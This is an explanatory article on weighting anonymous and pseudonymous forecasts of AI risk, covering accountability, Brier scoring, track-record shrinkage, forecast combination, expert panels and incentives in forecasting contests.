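# How much weight anonymous and unaccountable forecasts should get in AI risk judgments

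## What anonymous, pseudonymous and unaccountable forecasts are

A forecast is a stated probability that some event will happen by some date. Governments, insurers, AI companies and grant-makers use forecasts to judge risks from artificial intelligence, partly because many of the harms have no history from which to estimate their frequency. Some of these forecasts are published under a person's name. Others are published under only an account name or reported in a news story with no name, and often the forecaster loses nothing if the forecast turns out wrong.

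Suppose an official must decide this month whether to pay for extra protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The question is whether such an attack will cause more than $100 billion in damage before the end of 2030, and the official holds five forecasts (the numbers are invented):

- A panel of named experts gives 15%.
- A pseudonymous account on a forecasting website, with several years of scored forecasts behind it, gives 4%.
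- Thirty accounts on the same website, all opened in the past week, give 30% each.
- An unnamed employee of an AI company, quoted in a news story, gives 50%.
- A forecasting bot, meaning an AI system that submits forecasts under an account name, gives 6%.

The last four differ in ways that affect how much the official should trust them, though many people would call them all anonymous.

### Five properties behind one word

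The word "anonymous" conflates five separate properties: whether anyone knows the forecaster's legal identity, whether a lasting pseudonym links the forecaster's predictions to one another, whether outsiders can check the forecaster's track record, whether the forecaster faces any consequence for being wrong, and whether what looks like one forecaster is really one source. Strictly, a forecast is anonymous only if nobody can link it to a person or to any other forecast by the same source. A pseudonym is a lasting name that links a source's forecasts to one another without linking them to a person.

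A well-known person can make forecasts without having a scored record. Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, and *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay that circulated in 2022, argued that he had claimed or implied a forecasting record without having one. The essay requires that the forecasts in a record be on file in advance, be clear enough that people agree afterwards whether the event happened, include numbers, and be numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Yudkowsky said he didn't give dates because he feared that explicit probabilities would be worse than the intuitions behind them. The essay also credits him with a bet against the economist Bryan Caplan, so he used his legal name and faced a real consequence for error, but still had no track record.

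Forecasting platforms, websites where users submit probabilities on set questions and are scored once the answers are known, often publish a forecaster's record without a real name. On Metaculus, one of the largest, a public account page lists 1,215 predictions on 558 questions, of which 237 have resolved, meaning the site has settled the outcome by the question's stated criteria. A reader can use those figures without knowing who made the predictions. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, hides users' names on its leaderboards by default, but its main accuracy ranking includes only users with at least ten scored forecasts across five studies. The RAND Forecasting Initiative posts scores for individual questions, including one on whether a Chinese language model would reach the top three of a public leaderboard.

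A pseudonym alone guarantees much less. An entrant called "Small Singapore" beat about 3,300 people in a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten to forecast fifty questions about 2023. The blog's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reported that the winner gave no other information and answered no emails, so the organiser could not deliver the prize money or tell whether the win was luck. Two years later, the blog's *Open Thread 419* (2026) named a well-known forecaster, Peter Wildeford, as the winner of a later contest with 2,975 entrants. The organiser did not know any of the next four people, and invited whoever had built the bots in ninth and eleventh place to write in.

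Experts can be publicly named as members of a panel while their individual forecasts stay anonymous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Most of them are named as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, but the researchers collected the answers anonymously and published only group results. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%, and readers cannot tell what any one expert estimated. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons without names, and revise. The method hides names to keep participants from deferring to the most senior expert. It is well established in the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*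 (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI conducted between 2014 and 2024.

Forecasters can also face consequences without using a legal name. *Anon Terminology v0.33* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), a computer security glossary, describes two ways to hold a pseudonym to account. The holder can attach money to it to cover claims, or a trusted third party can check the holder's identity, vouch for it, and agree to reveal it under defined circumstances. Prediction markets use the first method. Traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and if a share that pays $1 when the event happens trades at 6 cents, the implied probability is about 6%. A trader who is wrong loses the stake, whatever name is on the account, though on play-money markets the trader loses only standing.

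Reputation can have a similar effect. The philosophers Brennan and Pettit (2004) point out in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that a good reputation is worth having even when it attaches only to a pseudonym. The holder of a new pseudonym can drop it after a failure and lose almost nothing. A forecaster whose old account has a good record therefore has more to lose than one with a week-old account, even though neither uses a real name.

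The number of names on a set of forecasts may differ from the number of people behind them. A group of French mathematicians wrote as "Nicolas Bourbaki", whom scholars took for a single distinguished mathematician. Voltaire used 176 pseudonyms, by Brennan and Pettit's count. Metaculus forbids entering a competition more than once and disqualifies people who use several identities to do so. But its rules mention proof of identity only as something a winner may have to supply to collect a prize, so an entrant who never claims one may never have to prove who they are. Two accounts can also share a source openly. The rules of Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, for example, invited people to run a bot alongside their own account. When one hostile actor poses as many, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack.

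Set against these properties, the official's five forecasts look like this:

| Forecast | Legal identity known | Lasting name | Checkable record | Consequences for error | One voice, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named panel | Yes, but not tied to answers | No | No | Almost none | Probably |
| Pseudonymous account | No | Yes | Yes | Loss of standing | Probably |
| Thirty new accounts | No | Too new to tell | No | None | No assurance |
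| Unnamed insider | To the journalist only | No | No | None | Yes, if the journalist checked |
| Forecasting bot | Sometimes, for its operator | Yes | Only if its questions have resolved | Loss of ranking | Operator may run other accounts |

### Two kinds of accountability

Accountability means having to answer to someone for a judgment. Outcome accountability rewards or penalizes forecasters according to whether their forecasts prove right, while process accountability requires them to justify how they reached their forecasts, whatever happens afterwards. An analyst who gave a 5% chance to an attack that then occurred would lose points under outcome accountability, but might keep full marks under process accountability if the reasoning was sound and 5% was a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

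In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, written for a US National Academies volume on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note that the effects of accountability depend on many things, including who the audience is, whether it outranks the analyst, and whether the analyst knows its views before handing in the work. An analyst who knows what the boss thinks may be tempted to please the boss instead of getting the answer right, and putting a legal name on the report makes that temptation stronger.

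In the official's case, the pseudonymous account is under outcome accountability, because every forecast it makes will eventually affect its public score. The expert panel resembles the one that Saeri and colleagues ran, where participants could share written reasons anonymously with the other experts, which is a weak form of process accountability. The insider may be taking a large personal risk, since talking to a journalist could get them fired. But that risk would be the same if the forecast were careless, so it is some evidence of the insider's sincerity and very little evidence of the forecast's accuracy.

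Process accountability, which judges how a forecaster reached a forecast, can start as soon as the forecast arrives. For now, it is the only kind available for a forecast about 2050, because outcome accountability is impossible until the question resolves.

### Calibration, scores and averages

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, a forecaster who gave 70% to each of ten events was calibrated on them if seven occurred. But calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell dangerous cases from safe ones. If one in twenty events of some type happens, anyone who gives every such event a 5% chance will look perfectly calibrated.

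The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

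An aggregate is one forecast made by combining many. The simplest is an average, which turns 80% and 90% into 85%. Metaculus instead takes a median that gives recent forecasts more influence. The choice of method matters when forecasts are far apart. The official's five forecasts, for example, have an average of 21% and a median of 15%. Aggregates usually do well. In the 2023 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten, the plain average of all participants scored at the 95th percentile of individual entrants, even though the organiser knew almost nothing about most of them. Individual errors tend to cancel unless the whole group is biased in the same direction, as thirty accounts run by one person would be.

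A weight is the share of an average that one forecast supplies, and the weights add up to one. Giving the panel three quarters and the pseudonymous account one quarter, and ignoring the rest, yields 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 4% = 12.25%. How much a weight matters depends on how far the forecast stands from the others. If the others average *r* and the forecast in question is *f*, then giving it weight *w* produces

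*r* + *w*(*f* − *r*).

The official's other four forecasts average just under 14%, so giving the insider's 50% a weight of one fifth raises the result by about seven points. The same weight on a forecast of 14% would change almost nothing, so the official would not need to examine its source. A spreadsheet can also end up with weights that nobody chose. If each of the thirty new accounts is counted as a separate forecast, the average rises from 21% to about 29%, and most of the forecasts in it come from whoever opened the accounts.

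### Why AI risk is a hard case

A record of scored forecasts would settle much of this if AI questions resolved quickly, but many of the important ones do not. In April and May 2026, experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public forecast when artificial general intelligence would exist, as part of a standing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The term meant roughly a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a middle estimate of 2050. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that the system exists, so someone who answered 2050 may wait decades for a score that depends on the opinions of whoever is then on the panel.

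In the meantime, forecasters can earn scores on shorter-term questions, such as how well AI systems will do on a given test by the end of the year. Whether skill on these questions carries over to long-range ones is disputed. Defenders of unscored experts say that short-term questions cannot reveal good long-range judgment. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* replies that calibrated and uncalibrated forecasters may both turn out hopeless at thirty-year questions, but that anyone who does well is more likely to have been at least calibrated on three-year questions. This seems right as a bet, though it rests on argument rather than measurement.

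Forecasts of catastrophe can be hard to score even when their dates are near. The panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled was forecasting to 2030, and its definition of "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a civilisational scale. People could argue for years about whether the last of these had occurred. Risks such as misaligned AI also have no historical base rates to anchor a forecast, whereas cybercrime does. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts are "not forecasters with a track record". They also warn against comparing the panel's figures with tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, because one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. An official who averaged the two sets would be combining forecasts of different events.

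In the extreme case of human extinction, forecasters can be penalized only for overestimating the risk. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so a trader who thinks extinction is likely has no financial reason to buy the shares, and the price will be too low whatever traders believe. Reputation has the same problem. A forecaster who says 40% by 2035 will look foolish in 2036 if everyone is still here, but one who says 0.1% can never be embarrassed, because nobody would be left to see the mistake.

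Many AI forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Company leaders raise money on the promise of rapid progress, safety organisations raise it on the prospect of danger, and people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than those who do not. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. That gap does not show who was distorting, because those leaders can see systems that the public cannot. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts may have commercial or policy interests, and they argue that anonymous collection and group reporting limit the influence of any one person's interests. These measures probably do make a self-serving answer less rewarding, but they also stop readers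 from checking whether the panellists who work for AI companies answered differently from the rest.

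## How long a track record must be to earn extra weight

To combine the five forecasts of a $100 billion cyberattack sensibly, the official needs some idea of how large each source's errors tend to be. A scored record is the most direct evidence of that, but a short record mostly reflects luck, and weights based on luck can make a combined forecast worse than a plain average. The number of resolved questions needed depends on how much scores vary from question to question and how much forecasters differ in skill.

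### From errors to weights

Suppose two forecasters each miss the true probability of an event by some amount, too high as often as too low, and one's misses reveal nothing about the other's. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be their error variances, meaning the averages of their squared misses. If the first forecaster gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has an error variance of

*w*²*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)²*v*₂.

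The combined forecast's error variance is smallest when *w* = *v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), which weights each forecaster in proportion to one over their error variance. The same rule holds for any number of forecasters with unrelated errors. If one typically misses by 10 percentage points and the other by 20, the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, and the better forecaster should get four fifths of the weight. The combination then has an error variance of 0.008. Equal weights would give 0.0125, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone.

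We can't observe true probabilities, so we can't measure these variances directly, but we can measure Brier scores. If an event has true probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term reflects the forecaster's error. The first reflects the unpredictability of the event, and it can be large. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulates a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A player who knew all the true probabilities would still average a Brier score of about 0.17 per question.

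In such a tournament, two forecasters with average Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.20 have error variances of about 0.01 and 0.03, so the better one deserves three times the weight. Weighting them by one over their raw Brier scores would split the weight 53 to 47 and lose most of the information about how much they differ. The useful quantity is the gap between two forecasters' scores on the same questions, because the unpredictable part cancels out. Records on different questions are much harder to compare. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments in which events happened at different rates.

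### When forecasters share their mistakes

The rule above assumes unrelated errors, but forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistake. Suppose *n* forecasters each have error variance *v*, and the errors of every pair have correlation *ρ*. Their plain average has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. An average of *m* forecasters with unrelated errors would have *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent ones the group is worth:

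*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, 100 forecasters are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more would never bring the figure above two. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine. Thirty accounts that one person runs to post the same number have a correlation of 1, so they count as one forecaster. Bots built on the same AI model probably share many errors too.

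*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom submit the same number while one submits a very different number. A plain average gives the outlier one twentieth of the weight. But if the other nineteen agree only because they relied on the same information, they should count as one forecaster, and the outlier should get about half the weight.

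Shared errors also change how much weight a mediocre record should get. The earlier pair of forecasters typically miss by 10 and 20 points. If their errors are unrelated, the weaker forecaster gets a fifth of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker forecaster's best weight is zero, because their forecast is then just a noisier version of the better one. At higher correlations the formula gives the weaker forecaster a negative weight, which few people would be willing to use on real data.

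### Separating skill from luck

The luck in a comparison comes from the outcomes. If two forecasters give *q*₁ and *q*₂ and the outcome is *X*, which is 1 or 0, the gap between their Brier scores is

(*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 2*X*).

The standard deviation of *X* is at most one half, so the standard deviation of the gap in Brier scores on one question is at most the distance between the two forecasts. Averaging over *N* independent questions divides this standard deviation by the square root of *N*. MacKay calculates that if two forecasters' predictions typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, the gap in their mean Brier scores has to exceed 0.02 before luck is a poor explanation.

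Most short records fail that test, but they still carry some information. The standard way to use it is to shrink the observed record towards the average of the group. Suppose the one-question gap between a forecaster and the group has a standard deviation of *σ*, and true skill varies across forecasters with a standard deviation of *τ*. After *n* questions, the best guess at the forecaster's true lead is the observed lead multiplied by

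*n*/(*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²).

If *σ* = 0.15 and *τ* = 0.02, for example, both in Brier points, then *σ*²/*τ*² is 56.25, and a record counts for half of its face value after about 56 resolved questions. The noise figure is realistic, since Aldous's model tournament would produce about that much noise between one forecaster who was off by 10 percentage points on every question and another who was off by 15. By a rough calculation, the more accurate of the two would come out ahead over 100 questions only about four times in five.

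The shrunken lead can then go into the weighting rule. Consider an account whose average Brier score is 0.02 better than its group's, in a group whose average member has an error variance of 0.03. If all errors are unrelated, the account earns roughly these weights:

| Resolved questions | Share of the lead that counts | Weight compared with an average member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 15% | 1.1 |
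| 56 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.7 |
| 237 | 81% | 2.2 |
| 441 | 89% | 2.4 |
| No limit | 100% | 3.0 |

The row for 237 matches the number of resolved questions on the public Metaculus account described earlier. The top row applies to every strictly anonymous forecast, because such a forecast has no track record. It gets the weight of an average member of the group it came from, which may be a lot if the group is a panel of vetted experts and very little if anyone can join.

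Showing that one forecaster is better than another takes a much longer track record than justifying some extra weight. If their true scores differ by 0.02 and the noise in that difference is 0.15 per question, the expected gap divided by its noise (*z*) is 0.02√*n*/0.15. This reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 216 questions. Even then, the better forecaster has only a 50% chance of passing the threshold, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80% chance takes about 441 questions. If the true difference were 0.01, both numbers would be four times as large. By comparison, a series of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community asked 481 questions over four seasons. But an official who has to decide this month does not need a significant result and can use a best guess, which shrinkage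 provides for a record of any length.

These numbers are valid only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election may all depend on one result, and then the formula for the effective number of forecasters applies to the questions too. The numbers also require that nobody picked the account because of its score. In a contest with 3,300 equally skilled entrants and fifty questions, the same noise would put the winner about 0.075 ahead of the average through luck alone. That is nearly four times the 0.02 spread in true skill, so first place in a single contest of that size is weak evidence.

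Rare events require far longer records. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% and another gives 4% to each of many events whose true probability is 2%. The forecaster who says 1% is closer to the truth, but the expected lead is only 0.0003 Brier points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.0084. Reaching a *z* of 1.96 would take about 3,000 questions. In practice, the official could not use any record of rare-event forecasts to decide whether to trust the pseudonymous account's 4% over the bot's 6%, though the choice hardly affects the average. A good record on more ordinary questions can still help the official decide how seriously to take 4% when someone else gives 50%, if the skill carries over.

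### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have combined forecasts from rival models for more than fifty years, and they keep finding that a plain average does at least as well as one with weights estimated from past errors. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best of the many weighting schemes they compared often made little or no use of data on past performance.

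The two-forecaster case shows how this can happen even when one forecaster is better. If the best weight is *w*\*, using some other weight *w* adds (*v*₁ + *v*₂)(*w* − *w*\*)² to the error variance. A weight estimated from a track record therefore beats equal weighting only if it is usually closer to *w*\* than one half is.

Suppose the two forecasters' true error variances are 0.02 and 0.03, so the better one should get 60% of the weight. Knowing their skill perfectly would then reduce the error variance by only 4%, from 0.0125 with equal weights to 0.0120 with the best weights. If the estimated weight is typically off by 0.2, the variance rises to 0.0140, and the official would do better to weight the forecasters equally. Errors that large are easy to make. If the gap between the forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 on each question, the average gap after 50 questions has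 a standard error of about 0.021, twice the true gap of 0.01, and the weaker forecaster would have the better record about one time in three.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes the same problem in more general settings, where estimated "optimal" weights vary so much that they are often further from the true optimum than equal weights. It adds that weights fitted to one period may fail in the next if conditions change, while equal weights don't depend on any particular period. The possible gain from unequal weights is also small in many cases. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that if all forecasters have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation, the plain average is already the best combination. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal performance "arguably a plausible default" when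 it is unclear who is better.

The usual tests of forecast accuracy may explain part of the puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that they cannot distinguish between two sets of weights applied to the same forecasts, because variability in those forecasts can hide even large differences due to the weights. If so, a test that finds no benefit from weighting is weak evidence that there is none.

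All of this supports shrinkage, which starts from equal weights and moves away from them only as far as the record justifies. The puzzle arises most easily among forecasters of similar quality, such as rival economic models built by professionals. But in a group that mixes careful forecasters with careless ones, the differences in skill are larger, and even a short record can reveal some of those differences.

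### How far superforecasters kept their edge

The calculations above used an assumed value for *τ*, the true spread in skill. Data on forecasters who took part in more than one season give some idea of its actual value. The best-known data come from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won those intelligence-community tournaments. After a season of about nine months and over 100 questions, the project invited the most accurate 2% in each experimental group to become "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

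People chosen for a high score usually do worse the next time, because some of the score was luck. This is called regression toward the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters avoided it two years in a row and remained highly accurate across hundreds of questions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), citing a book by Good Judgment Project co-leader Philip Tetlock, reports that accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the same 70% but says there was some regression to the mean.

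These figures are hard to apply to a lone pseudonymous account because, even with a good record, it doesn't get the help that elite forecasters got from their teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates. People who did well in the first year therefore worked in better conditions in the second, which probably explains some of their lasting edge.

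Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 members of the project who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21 and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. The correlation between two equally long records estimates the shrinkage factor for records of that length, so this result implies that a record should get half weight after only about eight questions.

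Other data in the same chapter suggest that a track record must be longer. People's leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons had a correlation of 0.37 in one comparison and 0.44 in another. If people answered about 100 questions a season, a record would get half the weight only after roughly 130 to 170 questions. The invented figure of 56 falls between this estimate and the earlier one.

The most likely reason for the difference is that a random split compares people with themselves in the same period, with the same habits and free time. A season later, some will be trying less hard. The official is judging a forecast made now, after the record was earned, so the lower correlations are the better guide. They are also a reason to give recent questions more weight than old ones.

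Trading profits were even less stable. On the project's prediction markets, traders' earnings ranks in one season correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.25 and then 0.18, so a profitable market account needs a longer record to earn extra weight than an account with a good Brier score.

Skill also seems to carry over partly to different kinds of question. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, calibration on short-term questions had a correlation of 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones, and calibration inside an expert's specialty had a correlation of 0.39 with calibration outside it. This gives some support to the argument that a good record on short-term questions is a reason to trust someone on longer-term ones. It does not establish that a record in politics carries over to AI.

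For accounts with few resolved questions, the chapter tests other signs of skill among forecasters who worked alone. Having an advanced degree had a correlation of 0.01 with accuracy scores, and self-rated expertise had a correlation of zero. The correlation was 0.27 for reasoning tests and 0.32 for frequent updating of forecasts. The strongest sign available before any question resolved was closeness to the crowd's average forecast, at 0.60. None of these three useful signs requires a legal name. A reader would need one to check a degree, but the degree was useless as a sign of accuracy. However, anyone can get close to the crowd's average by copying it, and this measure counts against a forecaster who is right when most others are wrong.

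People who answered more questions were slightly less accurate on average. A long record makes a forecaster's skill easier to measure, but that skill may turn out to be poor.

### Expert panels weighted by past performance

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which dates from the late 1980s, is the best-known attempt to weight experts by measured performance. Public bodies have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. Analysts first ask each expert questions from the expert's field to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

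The analysts then compute two scores that together determine an expert's weight, as Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the stated ranges, and informativeness rewards narrow ranges. Very wide ranges may be accurate but earn little for informativeness, while narrow ranges that keep missing the true answers fail on accuracy.

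In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. These specialists were answering questions about their own subjects, so professional standing alone did not guarantee that their stated ranges were reliable.

Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of those 33 studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weights. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) ran a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated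 this with different splits. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies.

The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy, the performance-weighted panels scored 0.43 and the equally weighted ones scored 0.54. A perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. An official who worries most about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

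Cooke and colleagues also found that averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors about 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method did. But pooling the experts' full ranges with equal weights achieved most of that improvement, and performance weights reduced the typical error by only about another 12%. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true answer was 200. Pooling their full ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200 with either equal or performance weights.

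In the same study, the researchers tested directly whether differences between experts are just noise. They randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study, to see how much variation luck alone could produce. Luck alone should have put the real panel's average accuracy in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it landed there in 20. The researchers estimate that experts' differences might still be pure noise in about a fifth of the panels.

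Weights for individual experts were much less reliable than the method as a whole. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. This instability is the estimation problem behind the combination puzzle, and a reason not to read much into any one expert's weight after a dozen questions.

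The method can still work on such short tests, probably for two reasons. Asking for a range for a quantity reveals more about an expert than asking a yes-or-no question. Experts with no practice at stating uncertainty also differ greatly, so *τ* is large and a few questions can identify the worst. A forecasting site's regular users, who learn from their scores, are probably more alike and would take longer to tell apart. Cooke invented the method and is also an author of its main validation studies, so more tests by people with no stake in it would be valuable, although the data are public and others can check them.

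### What Metaculus gained from weighting accounts by record

Metaculus ran the most relevant large experiment on pseudonymous accounts. For years it computed two aggregates for each question. The Community Prediction was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to accounts with better past performance, then pushed the result away from 50% to correct for typical human biases.

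On 1,710 resolved questions, the record-weighted aggregate had a mean Brier score of 0.087 at the time of resolution, against 0.092 for the community median. On the 334 questions that had been open for at least a year when they resolved, the scores a year before resolution were 0.111 and 0.145. Weighting by record may help more at long range because forecasters then have to rely on judgment, whereas shortly before resolution most of them have seen the same decisive news. But some of the gain may have come from extremising, and these scores don't show how much.

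Other comparisons found a smaller difference. Averaged over the whole time questions were open, the scores were 0.122 and 0.127, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports almost equal scores of 0.107 and 0.108.

Listening only to the best accounts isn't necessarily the official's best option either. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* used Metaculus data to compare the whole crowd with groups of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best records. It suggests that anyone choosing between the two should consider the crowd, especially if they can weight its members by past performance. It also cites work by Mannes and colleagues on 90 data sets, in which a select group did slightly better than the full crowd. Dropping people removes weak forecasters but leaves fewer independent errors to cancel out.

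Metaculus retired the record-weighted aggregate in November 2024. As of October 2025, its headline figure was the Community Prediction, which excluded bots by default, and the old aggregate was available only in a separate tool for exploring the data. The platform still uses track records to recruit its paid Pro Forecasters. But in the headline figure, a forecast from a week-old human account counts as much as an equally recent one from an account with hundreds of resolved questions, so an official who wants to weight forecasts by track record must do so separately.

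## What scoring rules reward, and where they fail

A track record shows how accurate a forecaster's past reports were. To rely on it now, the official also needs some assurance that the forecaster still reports what they believe. A scoring rule can give even an anonymous forecaster a reason to be honest, but that reason weakens or disappears under conditions common in AI forecasting.

### Why the Brier score needs no name

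Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, their expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so an honest report is better than any other.

The proof applies equally to a professor, a week-old account and a bot, as long as each aims only for a low score. This is the strongest theoretical case for ignoring identity. If the official knew that all five sources were trying only to minimise a proper score, she would learn nothing more about their honesty from their names, and she could judge their accuracy from their records alone.

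The score also rewards research. Someone who knows nothing about a question and says 50% expects a score of 0.25. If a week of reading would move them to either 10% or 90%, they can expect 0.09 instead. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and points out that people who earn the same whatever they say have no financial reason to make an effort. This applies to the unnamed insider in the news story.

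The proof assumes that the question is given, but on most platforms forecasters choose their questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that ranking people by average Brier score can reward them for skipping questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly, because they can expect an honest answer to worsen their average. The site then gets no forecast from them on the most uncertain questions.

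The penalty for a small lie is also tiny, so even a weak competing motive can outweigh it. Shading a forecast by 10 percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.01, and shading it by one point worsens it by 0.0001.

### When only first place pays

Most forecasting contests rank entrants by score and reward those at the top, which can give entrants a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely. Reporting 60% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while reporting 100% gives 0.40, and lower scores are better. But if this is the contest's only question and rivals' forecasts range from 50% to 70%, the honest report will lose to the 70% forecast if the event happens and to the 50% forecast if it doesn't. A report of 100% would win if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks is 60% likely.

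Real contestants do choose forecasts to improve their chances of placing well. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data science site Kaggle. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

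Entrants still have a reason to exaggerate when a contest has more questions. Bold forecasts widen the range of total scores an entrant might get, and the winner among thousands of entrants usually comes from the lucky end of that range. An official who takes a single number from a contest leader should therefore suspect that it is more extreme than the leader's real belief.

Exaggeration may do much less harm to an average of contest entries than to individual entries. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all rely partly on the same public information, so averaging their forecasts gives that information too much weight, and exaggeration corrects for this. More sophisticated ways of combining forecasts can correct for it directly, and they work better with honest forecasts.

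### Contests designed for honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. A fixed rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* entrants, each has a chance of winning equal to

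1/*n* + (1/*n*)(own score − average score of the others),

where the score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Suppose there are two entrants, one says 80%, the other says 60%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.96 and 0.84, and their chances of winning the prize are 56% and 44%. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so the only way to improve their own chance is to improve their own expected score, and the Brier proof applies again.

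The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins, because nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*. In a contest with 3,300 entrants, someone who gave 100% to everything that happened and 0% to everything else would have at most a 1 in 1,650 chance of the prize. Every account also starts with a 1/*n* chance, so people can improve their odds by opening more accounts.

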